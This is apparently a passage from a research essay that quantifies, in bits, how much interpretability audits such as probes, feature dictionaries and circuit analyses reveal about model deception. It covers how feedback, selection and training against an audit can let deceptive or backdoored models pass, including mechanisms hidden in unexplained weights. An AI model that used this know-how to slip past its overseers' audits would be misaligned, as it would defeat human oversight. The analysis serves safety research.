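If a circuit has 100 nodes in a fixed order, and each connection runs from an earlier node to a later one, there are 4,950 possible connections. Choosing 500 of them takes

log₂ C(4,950, 500) ≈ 2,330 bits

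The auditor must also say which components the nodes are. Goodfire's dictionary for GPT-2 has 589,824 features, and specifying 100 of them takes about 1,390 more bits. The strengths of the connections and a description of each node would add more.

| Reading | Calculation | Width in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe verdict | flagged or not | 1 |
| Probe score | 256 levels | 8 |
| Active features on one token | 64 of 65,536 | 728 |
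| The same with strengths | 7 more bits for each active feature | 1,176 |
| Wiring of a circuit | 500 of 4,950 possible connections | 2,330 |
| The same with the choice of nodes | 100 of 589,824 features | 3,720 |

Every one of these readings is subject to the same limit of 0.286 bits on the question of deception.

The width of a circuit account is a poor guide to its quality, because a better account is often shorter. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, down to about one nonzero weight in a thousand. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do a given task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

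One circuit decides whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, so describing its wiring takes about 35 bits by the method above. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another identifies its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. From this mechanism, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly, which they could not have predicted from a probe score of 8 bits. The test confirmed the prediction, and the same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability.

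Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match frontier models. They propose instead to train a sparse model alongside an existing model, with learned maps between the two, and suggest doing this for a narrow topic such as deception. So far they have tried it only on simple coding tasks.

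For ordinary models, researchers use attribution graphs. They train a substitute for part of each layer, called a transcoder, that computes the layer's output from sparse features, then trace how the features influence one another on one prompt. Goodfire's best substitute for GPT-2 reached 59% token accuracy, so a model that ran on the features alone would get about two in five tokens wrong. Researchers can make the graph match the real model on a given prompt by adding the missing part as "error nodes", but these have no interpretation. Gao and colleagues note that the original version of the method also doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that its connections are too noisy to interpret across prompts, so researchers need a new graph for each one.

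### When several circuits fit

A long account might also be one of several that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed all 56 logic formulas of a certain depth that compute the same function as a tiny "exclusive or" network. Four of them mapped validly onto the network's neurons. Choosing one formula out of 56 takes 5.8 bits, and the evidence from the network supplied only 3.8. They also observed that papers on the subject routinely refer to "the circuit" for a task, as though there could be only one.

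Circuits are not always unique in larger models either. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and rarer when it is confident. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this lack of a unique answer is the common cause of many of the field's failures.

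Competing circuits matter less for an audit if they do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the inputs, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. If that is typical, two auditors could find different circuits and still reach the same verdict.

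Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found nearly the opposite on GPT-2, using the same kind of "Mary and John" sentences. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings for the circuit-finding software, with each setting taken from a published implementation. About half of the combinations produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Two circuits often had similar overall accuracy, but the sentences they got right overlapped barely more than chance would predict.

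Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement identified the part of the model responsible for the behaviour and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of settings. The most common statement (41%) located the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) in the late layers.

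A circuit with 200 of the model's 32,491 connections takes about 1,750 bits to write down. The nine possible statements have an entropy of 2.3 bits at the frequencies Mahale found. But there was only one model, so all 2.3 bits came from the analyst's settings and could not help tell one model from another.

Comparing only circuits of equal size, and leaving size out of the statement, reduces the disagreement to 27%. At equal size, the circuits were also more consistent than random ones, so they carry some information. The study covers one small model and one task, but an auditor who reports a circuit without trying other reasonable settings still can't know how much of the account describes the model.

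### What processing can and can't add

Each step of an audit works on the output of the step before. The model produces activations, the autoencoder turns them into features, the auditor reads the labels and finally writes a verdict. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that such a chain can't create information about the original property:

I(property; verdict) ≤ I(property; features) ≤ I(property; activations)

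If the verdict depends only on the features, someone who has the features learns nothing more about the property from the verdict. The features and verdict together therefore carry as much information about the property as the features alone. The verdict alone can't carry more than the two together, so it can't carry more than the features. The inequality fails if the auditor uses outside knowledge, such as how the developer trained the model, because the verdict then depends on more than the features.

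Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes a related argument without probabilities. If an observer can't distinguish two cases, anything the observer computes must be the same for both. A probe that gives deceptive and honest representations the same reading therefore can't prove that deception is absent. A pass from an instrument that is too coarse also looks the same as a pass from an adequate one, so the auditor gets no warning.

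By this reasoning a sparse autoencoder looks pointless, as it can only lose information. What it can do is make information easier to get at. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer is able to compute. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules available to the observer, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X carries about Y is

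I_𝒱(X→Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|X)

Here H_𝒱(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any rule in 𝒱 can achieve, where p is the probability the rule assigns to the true answer given X. H_𝒱(Y) is the same quantity when the rule is not given X. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a model lies half the time. One of its activations is 0 when it isn't lying and either +1 or −1, equally often, when it is. The activation determines whether the model is lying, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. A linear probe can't use this information, because lying raises the activation as often as it lowers it. An autoencoder can replace the activation with two features, one that is 1 when the activation is +1 and one that is 1 when it is −1. A linear probe can add these features and recover the full bit. The autoencoder adds no information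 about lying, but it raises the information usable by a linear probe from 0 to 1 bit.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains the definition with the more extreme case of encryption, where decrypting a text increases the information that an ordinary reader can use. Usable information doesn't follow all the rules of standard information. For example, Xu and colleagues point out that the uncertainty about two variables need not equal the uncertainty about the first plus the uncertainty that remains about the second once the first is known.

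An auditor can measure something similar with description-length probing, which counts the bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. Voita and Titov introduced it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) because a probe's accuracy can be misleading. With enough training data, a probe sometimes does about as well on random representations as on those of a trained model, as *EigenNoise* (2022) notes.

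Sending the labels for 1,000 transcripts, half of them deceptive, takes 1,000 bits without the activations. If the sender and receiver both have the activations, the sender might transmit the first 100 labels at one bit each, and then both train the same probe on those 100. After that, a label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. When the probe is 90% confident, the label takes 0.15 bits if the prediction is correct and 3.3 bits if it is wrong. Both sides retrain the probe as more labels arrive. If the total is 400 bits, the activations have saved 600.

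Two sets of activations could yield equally accurate probes, but the set that needs more examples to reach that accuracy has a longer code. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes another version of the method, in which the code length includes the bits needed to send the probe's parameters as well as those needed to correct its mistakes. In both versions, the length reflects how hard the pattern is to find, which matters to an auditor who has only a few confirmed examples of deception to learn from.

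### Reducing an account to "clean"

Audits often end in a one-bit verdict of "clean" or "not clean". On a single question, this may lose little information on average. The earlier probe flags 95% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. If the auditor also marks some passing scores as borderline, covering 4% of all deceptive models and 4% of all honest ones, the three-way result conveys 0.232 bits, against 0.224 for pass or fail.

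That difference of less than a hundredth of a bit matters to anyone who relies on a "clean" verdict. In the batch of 10,000, a model with a low score has a 1 in 1,806 chance of being deceptive, while a model with a borderline score has a 1 in 20 chance, the same as before the audit. The verdict covers both groups, and the average chance across them is 1 in 377.

The loss is much larger when an account bears on several questions. Suppose an auditor checks for ten independent faults, each present in 5% of models. Their combined uncertainty is 2.86 bits. Even if the auditor detects every fault perfectly, a verdict on whether the model has any fault conveys only 0.97 bits. It also doesn't identify which faults are present, which the developer needs to know to fix them. Reporting that information, however, gives the developer's next training run more to exploit.

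A finer scale would help. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes letter grades for claims about circuits and a checklist of the evidence each claim should include. The grades describe how well the evidence supports an explanation, not how safe the model is.

### What a wider signal can still buy

Even if a good probe already conveys 0.224 of 0.286 bits, further analysis can greatly reduce the risk among models that pass, because the bits are an average over all models. Suppose circuit analysis reduces the false-clean rate from 5% to 0.5% and still flags 1% of honest models. The relevant information rises by only 0.021 bits, to 0.245, while the chance that a passing model is deceptive falls from 1 in 377 to 1 in 3,763. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, that tenfold reduction could easily justify the extra analysis.

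A second signal can do the same if its errors are different. If two audits each have a false-clean rate of 5% and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of deceptive models pass both. If they miss the same models, 5% pass both and the second audit adds nothing. Mahran proves that, for monitors in general, an extra monitor helps only if it distinguishes cases that none of the existing monitors can. A probe and a feature inventory produce different kinds of output, but their errors aren't independent if they read the same layer, because both will fail when the signs of deception are in another layer.

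Wide signals can also reveal things the auditor didn't think to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without labels. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are best used to discover unknown concepts. An auditor who finds an unexpected feature can then build a narrow, well-tested probe for it.

These gains from wide signals are less certain in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested. It also finds that different methods use incompatible metrics, so published results don't show which of the three signals carries the most relevant information about a given model.

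### Could a complete account rule out a hidden mechanism?

A complete account of a model would include any bad mechanism, but completeness alone is not much use to an auditor. Every developer already has a complete account of its model in the parameters, which determine what the model does on every input. For a model with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, that account is 16 billion bits long, and no auditor can read it.

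Human-readable accounts cover much less. The four central components of Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket-counting circuit have 283 such connections. The remaining connections are probably harmless, but testing the circuit on its own task can't show that, because a backdoor could use them on an input the task never includes. Recording every connection is very different from explaining one task. At a density of one nonzero weight in a thousand, recording each nonzero weight's position takes about 11.4 bits, so a sparse model with 10 million nonzero weights would need about 114 million bits for the positions alone.

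A complete account would therefore have to cover every input and limit the effect of whatever it leaves unexplained. Compact proofs try to do both. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote programs that take a model's weights and return a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Without an explanation of how the model works, such a program would have to run it on every possible input, which means about 17 million runs for a model that picks the largest of four numbers with 64 possible values each. An explanation lets the program check whole groups of inputs at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general way to judge explanations, since a more faithful one gives a shorter proof and a tighter guarantee.

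Gross and colleagues worked with one-layer models on this toy task. Their main obstacle was "structureless errors", the small parts of the weights that no explanation covers. Because the guarantee has to hold in the worst case, the program must assume the most harmful possible effect for every one of these parts, and the errors compound. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden mechanism faces the same difficulty, because the mechanism could be in the part that remains unexplained.

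Even an account that covers everything might not be enough, because the auditor still has to recognize a bad mechanism when they see it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake, which is assuming a component has a meaningful role just because the model depends on it and a probe can read information from it.

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks whether two mechanisms could be different yet impossible to distinguish efficiently. Its best example is the Fermat test, which checks whether a number *n* is prime by picking a random smaller number *a* and testing whether *aⁿ* leaves remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Primes pass for every choice of *a*, but so do some rare composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

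The account of how the Fermat test works has no gaps, but following its steps on 561 doesn't reveal whether the number passed because it is prime or because of a coincidence among its factors. ARC worries that a model could predict good outcomes in a similar way, with nothing in its computation to distinguish a real success from a tampered sensor. ARC argues that interpretability couldn't help in that case, however well someone understood the model.

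Mathematicians eventually found efficient tests that tell primes from Carmichael numbers, and ARC knows of no clear case where two distinct mechanisms lack a known efficient test to separate them, so the example isn't a proof. Still, ARC puts only about a 20% chance on there being a true theorem that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart and that is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

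## Mathematical limits on how much selection a signal can absorb

Several theorems limit how much guided search can raise an audit's false-clean rate. Many of the ideas come from statistics, where analysts face a similar problem when they keep reusing the same dataset. The limits are all measured in bits or nats, but they apply to different quantities, and an audit may not meet their assumptions.

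### Feedback about a hidden audit

Suppose the auditor keeps a random part of the audit secret, such as the choice of test prompts or the labelled transcripts used to fit a probe. Suppose also that any bad model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing if the developer picks it without knowing the secret part.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved a limit on what a developer could gain by learning about the draw. In their setting the secret part is a dataset and the failure is a false finding, but the proof works for any random draw. If β is the false-clean rate without feedback, and the developer gets b bits of feedback, then

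P(a bad model passes) ≤ 2ᵇ × β

Feedback of b bits can be any one of 2ᵇ messages, and for a fixed strategy each message leads to one particular model. The developer could therefore have listed all 2ᵇ models before the auditor made the draw. Each bad model on the list passes with probability at most β, so the chance that at least one of them passes is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is no more than 2ᵇβ. This bound holds regardless of the developer's skill or computing power.

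The limit depends on how many different histories the developer could see before it settles on a model. The table applies this to the audit with a β of 1 in 1,000.

| What the developer learns | Possible histories | Limit on the chance of a false pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.1% |
| Verdicts until the first pass, for at most ten rounds | 10 | 1% |
| One 8-bit score | 256 | 25.6% |
| Ten pass/fail verdicts in any order | 1,024 | None |
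| Ten 8-bit scores | 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴ | None |

A developer who stops at the first pass reaches round ten only by failing nine times in a row, so it could write down its ten models in advance. A developer who can collect all ten verdicts before committing to a model can learn far more from them. It might submit models it never means to release, just to find out what the audit passes and fails. Ten verdicts allow 1,024 histories, so the formula gives 102.4%, which sets no limit because it exceeds 100%.

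Verdicts that nearly always come out the same way carry little information. If at most one of the ten verdicts is a pass, only 11 histories are possible and the limit is 1.1%. Dwork and colleagues used this idea to design a method for reusing test data.

A wide reading therefore weakens the guarantee more if it goes back to the developer. An auditor can record 728 bits of active features for every token without weakening the guarantee, as long as the developer sees only the verdict. If the auditor sent back the features for a single token, there would be no guarantee unless β were below 2⁻⁷²⁸.

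The limit can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the hidden part is a ten-bit key, and a bad model passes only if the developer built it for the right key. A blind guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, and each bit of the key that the developer learns doubles that chance, which is the most the formula allows.

An auditor can offset more feedback by adding hidden tests. If each test independently has a 50% chance of exposing a bad model, each extra test halves β, the chance that a bad model passes without feedback, and so offsets one bit of feedback. Returning ten 8-bit scores, 80 bits in total, while keeping the chance of a false pass below 1% would then take 87 tests. If each test has only a 10% chance of exposing a bad model, it would take 571.

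Another option is to make a fresh draw every round. Feedback about old draws then doesn't help the developer pass the next one, so the chance of a false pass over ten rounds is at most 1%, even if the developer sees every reading in full.

Noise can also make a long reading count as only a few bits. Differential privacy adds noise to a released result so that changing any one item in the dataset changes the probability of any output by at most a small factor. Dwork and colleagues prove a bound under which, with 10,000 independent hidden items and a factor of about 1%, the release counts as roughly 3.5 bits, however long it is. The bound adds a 0.1% chance of failure, so the limit for the audit above would be 1.3%.

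An average number of bits can't safely replace the count of messages in the formula. Suppose the feedback reveals the whole ten-bit key one time in 20 and nothing otherwise. The average is half a bit, which would give a limit of 0.14%. The true chance of a false pass is 5.1%, because the developer passes whenever the key is revealed and has a small chance of guessing it otherwise. For the same reason, the 3.8 bits given earlier for MacDermott's audit can't serve as b, since that figure is the average feedback from redrawing until a pass.

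The most serious gap is that β has to hold for every bad model, but developers usually measure a false-clean rate across a batch of known bad models. A rate of 10% could arise in two ways. Every bad model might pass one draw in ten, in which case β is 10%. Or one bad model in ten might pass every draw because its signs of deception are in a layer that the probe never reads, in which case β is 100% for that model and keeping the prompts secret gives no protection. MacDermott worries about blind spots of this kind, where close to most failing models there is a misaligned one that passes.

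The theorem also limits the chance of a false pass, which differs from the share of passes that are false. For example, a developer whose methods never produce a good model has at most a 1% chance of a clean result within ten rounds, but any clean result it does get is false.

### How much a winning score overstates

Many audits return a graded score, and the developer wants to know how far to trust the score of the model it picked. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bounded the average overstatement. Let φᵢ be the score of candidate i, let μᵢ be the average score it would get over many repeats of the audit, and let T be the developer's choice. Then

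|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2·I(T; φ))

Here I(T; φ) is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the scores, and σ is the size of the noise. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose a developer audits 16 equally good models and keeps the highest scorer. The noise in the scores is normal with a standard deviation of 3 points. The choice is equally likely to be any of the 16, so the mutual information is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, and the bound on the average overstatement is 7.1 points. The actual average is 5.3 points. If the developer instead picked at random among the top four, the information would fall to ln 4 and the bound to 5.0 points.

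The overstatement is smaller when one candidate really is better. The noise then rarely changes which one wins, so the choice contains little information about the noise. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, Russo and Zou gave one of them a real advantage of 1 to 4 standard deviations, and the overstatement shrank as the advantage grew.

Selecting models for other reasons may not inflate the audit score at all. If a developer picks models on a coding benchmark whose noise is unrelated to the audit's, the mutual information between the choice and the audit's noise is zero, and so is the bias. A second audit that the developer runs after choosing also gives an unbiased score, however strongly the developer selected on the first.

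Unbiased here means equal on average to μᵢ, the average score over many repeats, which can differ from the model's true quality. If a probe always mistakes role-play for honesty, repeating the audit gives the same mistake, and the bound doesn't account for it. The bound also applies only to an average, so it doesn't give the probability of an especially misleading result.

### How much true quality selection can add

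The earlier limit of √(2K) standard deviations for a budget of K nats applies to true quality as well as to the score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* traces the square root to Russo and Zou.

The proof uses a standard fact about KL divergence. If P is K nats from Q, then for any function f, the average of f under P is at most K + ln E_Q[e^f]. Let R be a candidate's true quality, normally distributed under Q with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and choose f = t(R − μ). The logarithm then equals t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

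gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Because of the square root, doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

The bound can be useless for a yes/no property. A quantity between 0 and 1 satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = 1/2. Keeping only the models that pass MacDermott's audit takes 1.71 nats, so the bound allows the share of aligned models to rise from 10% to 103%, while the share actually rises to 50%.

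The formula also has no ceiling, although any audit signal rests on a limited amount of evidence. The main theorem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds one. It is about a language model that chooses responses using a score learned from human comparisons. Every possible response has a true quality, drawn independently from a normal distribution. For each prompt, a random fraction p of all responses are possible answers. The data consist of M comparisons, each of which records which of two responses is better. Then

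gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The extra term comes from counting the responses that the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are possible answers to the prompt at hand. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one gives average quality. At best, the system finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and their expected maximum is at most σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)).

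The fraction p measures how well evidence carries over from one prompt to another. Every comparison is relevant to every prompt if p is 1, but when p is tiny, most of the data concern responses that would make no sense as answers to the current prompt.

With 10,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the ceiling on divergence is ln 201, or 5.3 nats, which corresponds to a gain of 3.26 standard deviations. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about 545 candidates. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the corresponding gain to only 3.46 standard deviations.

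The theorem also has a lower bound. If the comparisons cover every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses, a system can achieve a gain of the same form, with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM) and a smaller constant. For large datasets and budgets, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. Random mistakes in the comparisons change the constant but not the form.

So beyond roughly ln(pM) nats, more optimization isn't guaranteed to help. The extra divergence can only go towards responses that the data don't cover, or towards quirks in how the score fills the gaps. True quality doesn't have to fall, because the proof uses an ideal score, equal to the expected quality of each response given the data, and optimizing that score harder never lowers average quality. Quality can fall only if the score fits the data imperfectly. Real scores do fit imperfectly, but the theorem doesn't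 predict how badly.

In an audit, the comparisons would correspond to confirmed cases of good and bad models, and p to the chance that a confirmed case is relevant to the kind of model being audited. Auditors have few confirmed cases of deception, and most of those were planted, so M and p are probably both small. With 50 cases and a p of 10%, the ceiling would be 2.4 nats, or about 3.5 bits.

That figure is only an analogy, since models aren't independent draws from a normal distribution. The theorem also assumes that the comparisons are fixed in advance, so the ceiling doesn't apply when an auditor examines and labels the models that selection turns up. Those labels add evidence about cases that the old evidence no longer covers, which is a good reason to keep labelling as selection goes on.

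### The shape of the errors

The square-root bounds assume that large errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied what happens when they aren't. They model the score as the true goal plus an error and look only at the highest-scoring candidates.

Suppose the true quality of a model is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the audit adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.94, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The table gives the average true quality of the models a developer keeps, for three such shapes. In the power-law column, large errors become about 1,000 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size.

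| Models kept | Selection | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Top 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Top 0.01% | 13.3 bits | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Top one in a million | 19.9 bits | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The three audits look the same at 3.3 bits of selection, but at 20 bits one is excellent and another is barely better than choosing at random.

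When errors are exponentially distributed, each additional point of error is less likely by the same factor. Once the passing score is above 1, raising it further removes the same proportion of good and mediocre models, so the average quality of the remaining models does not change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a "weak" form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless but harmless.

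Power-law errors lead to the "strong" form. An enormous score requires an enormous error, and errors that large are almost as common in poor models as in good ones. The highest scorers are therefore the models with the largest errors. Among the top scores, a higher score is a bad sign, so the developer would do better to stop selecting earlier.

When errors are normally distributed, larger errors become rarer at an increasing rate, so a real advantage in quality matters more as the passing score rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal is also normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates fades to zero, but extremely slowly. Stricter selection still yields better candidates. Even if errors vary as much as quality does, the top 1% by score average 1.88 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and the top one in a million average 3.50.

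They also give rough rules for when to stop selecting, based on the correlation between score and goal before selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the rule for normal errors allows about 35 bits of selection. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest keeping at least the top 14%, which is 2.8 bits. A developer can't use the correlation or a validation set of ordinary size to tell which rule applies, because the errors that distinguish the two cases are too rare to appear in a set that size.

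All of this assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which may be the least realistic assumption for an audit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if bad candidates have thicker-tailed errors than good ones, selection can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. Strong selection can also favor bad candidates when errors are normally distributed. Suppose a higher score is meant to indicate a cleaner model. Good models score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while 1% of models are deceptive and score −3 on average with a standard deviation of 3. Keeping only models that score above 0 takes one bit of selection and cuts the deceptive share from 1% to 0.3%. Raising the threshold to 2 takes 5.4 bits in total, and the deceptive share rises to 2.1%. At a threshold of 4, which takes 12.9 bits, 76% of the remaining models are deceptive.

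When errors have thick tails, a limit on KL divergence also fails to limit how much the average score can rise. Suppose errors follow the same kind of power law, in units where one error in x³ exceeds x. A trained model could behave like the reference model 99.5% of the time and otherwise give a response from the top billionth of scores. This takes at most 0.10 nats of divergence. Those scores are around 1,000 or more, so the average score rises by at least about 5, while true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't rise by more than 0.005. Giving responses from the top trillionth instead, slightly less often, takes the same divergence and raises the average score by about 37, and still rarer scores can raise it without limit. If scores were normally distributed, the same 0.10 nats could raise the average by less than half a standard deviation.

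Whether this applies to an audit depends on the scale of its score. A linear probe's log-odds have no upper limit, and a trainer can change them by making the model's activations larger. A probability can't be wrong by more than 1. Capping the score also limits the error, but it ties all the models at the cap, so the developer can't use the score to select further among them.

### What a fixed objective has to contain

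Developers can put an audit signal into a model's training objective, and a very capable system might then pursue that objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about its designer's wishes an objective must contain to be safe to pursue. They consider objectives that the designer fixes in advance and that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them.

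A simple version of their model shows how the theorem works. Each possible outcome is safe with probability s, independently of the others. The system can bring about only some outcomes, each with probability a, and the designer doesn't know which ones when writing the objective. The system then brings about whichever attainable outcome the objective ranks highest. For that outcome to be safe with probability V, the objective must contain at least

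(1/a) × D(V‖s) bits

about which outcomes are safe. D(V‖s) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability s.

The proof divides the outcomes at random into 1/a groups, only one of which will be attainable. Any group could be that one, so the designer has to rank a safe outcome first in each. Raising the chance of a safe top outcome from s to V takes at least D(V‖s) bits per group on average, and because the groups are independent, the bits add up across them. Marklund and colleagues describe the result as a contingency plan, which needs a safe fallback whenever the preferred outcome is unattainable.

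Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each is attainable with probability one in a million, and the designer wants a 50% chance of safety. The divergence is 3.98 bits, so the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A set of 300,000 yes/no comparisons contains at most 300,000 bits, and the weights of the earlier linear probe contain 65,536, so both are far too small.

The full theorem replaces s with a baseline based on how well a capable system would do on average if it pursued an objective unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues assume that this is much worse than acting at random, because the danger in their model comes from competence. A robot with an untrained controller falls over, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

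Half a megabyte is small, but for a coding agent they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate seems to confuse the length of a description with the information needed to choose. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 10 bits, even if writing it down takes a terabyte. The estimate is right only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

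The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same value. The factor 1/a then depends on how likely it is that the system can reach a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together.

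The conclusion depends on that argument, which could fail. Suppose a cell contains a million similar outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million probability of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the objective still needs 4 million bits. If each is attainable independently, there is a 63% chance that the system can reach at least one, and the requirement drops to about 6 bits. Real cases are probably somewhere in between, and nobody has measured where.

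The designer may also know more about the system's surroundings than the model allows. Running a system in a sandbox with few possible outcomes makes each more attainable and so reduces the number of contingencies. The theorem doesn't cover a designer who updates the objective after seeing what the system does, which is one of the remedies the paper proposes.

The other remedy is to limit capability. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the limit on information, some objective within that limit lets a sufficiently restrained system do better than any choice made without information. The restraint is a penalty for KL divergence from a harmless default policy, of the same form as in reinforcement learning. For example, suppose two policies look equally good in advance, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. A one-bit objective that identifies the better one raises the expected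 value from 0.5 to 0.6, provided the system chooses only between those two.

This result shows that a good combination of objective and restraint exists. It doesn't show whether a given audit signal is such an objective, how strong the penalty should be, or how large the gain is. A developer would still have to find the right amount of optimization by experiment.

### Which limit fits which audit

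The 2ᵇ limit suits an outside auditor who keeps the test prompts secret and controls what the developer hears. It gives a guarantee, but only against bad models that some draws of the audit would catch. If a developer trains several models and publishes the score of the best one, Russo and Zou's bound gives a correction for the noise in that score. The ceiling of ln(1 + 2pM) is more relevant when the signal was learned from a small number of confirmed cases, because it suggests how soon to stop and collect more cases.

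When a trainer optimizes directly against a score with no upper limit, the shape of the error distribution matters more than any divergence budget. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers the extreme case, in which a fixed signal must withstand a system that can find any outcome the signal rates highly. Current audits rarely have to meet that standard, but an audit that became a permanent part of a capable model's objective would have to.

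An audit has no single capacity for selection, such as 10 bits. About 10 bits of feedback remove the guarantee from an audit with a false-clean rate of 1 in 1,000, but a developer can redraw models independently through far more than 10 bits of selection without raising that rate. With thick-tailed errors, fewer than 3 bits may be too many. The 4 million bits in the last example are the minimum that the objective has to contain, not an amount of selection the audit can absorb.

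## Independent redraws and guided search compared

Two developers can use the same audit and apply the same number of bits of selection, yet end up with very different models. In MacDermott's example, redrawing until a model passes raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%, while training on the audit probably leaves it near 10%.

MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it really does speak French. Bob puts up a poster that announces the prize and the phrase, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money. The test is the same, but Bob gives people a reason to prepare for it.

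### Where the 2.47 bits go

Before any selection, 9% of models are aligned and pass, 1% are aligned and fail, 9% are misaligned and pass, and 81% are misaligned and fail. Redrawing until a pass keeps the two passing groups and makes each model in them 5.6 times as likely, which is 2.474 bits. KL divergence splits exactly into one part for the change in the aligned share and one for the changes within aligned and misaligned models:

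D(50%‖10%) + 0.5 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.737 + 0.076 + 1.661

The first 0.737 bits raise the aligned share from 10% to 50%. Another 0.076 bits remove the few aligned models that fail. The other 1.661 bits, two-thirds of the total, narrow the misaligned models down to the tenth that pass, which doesn't help the developer.

Training could use the same bits differently. If it left the aligned share at 10% and only made misaligned models better at passing, 2.474 bits would be enough to raise the false-clean rate from 10% to 93%. If it instead used every bit to make models aligned, 89% of them would be aligned.

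| Use of 2.47 bits | Aligned share of the resulting models | False-clean rate | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redrawing until a pass | 50% | 10% per attempt | 50% |
| Training that only hides misalignment | 10% | 93% | 10% |
| Training that only produces alignment | 89% | 10% | 99% |

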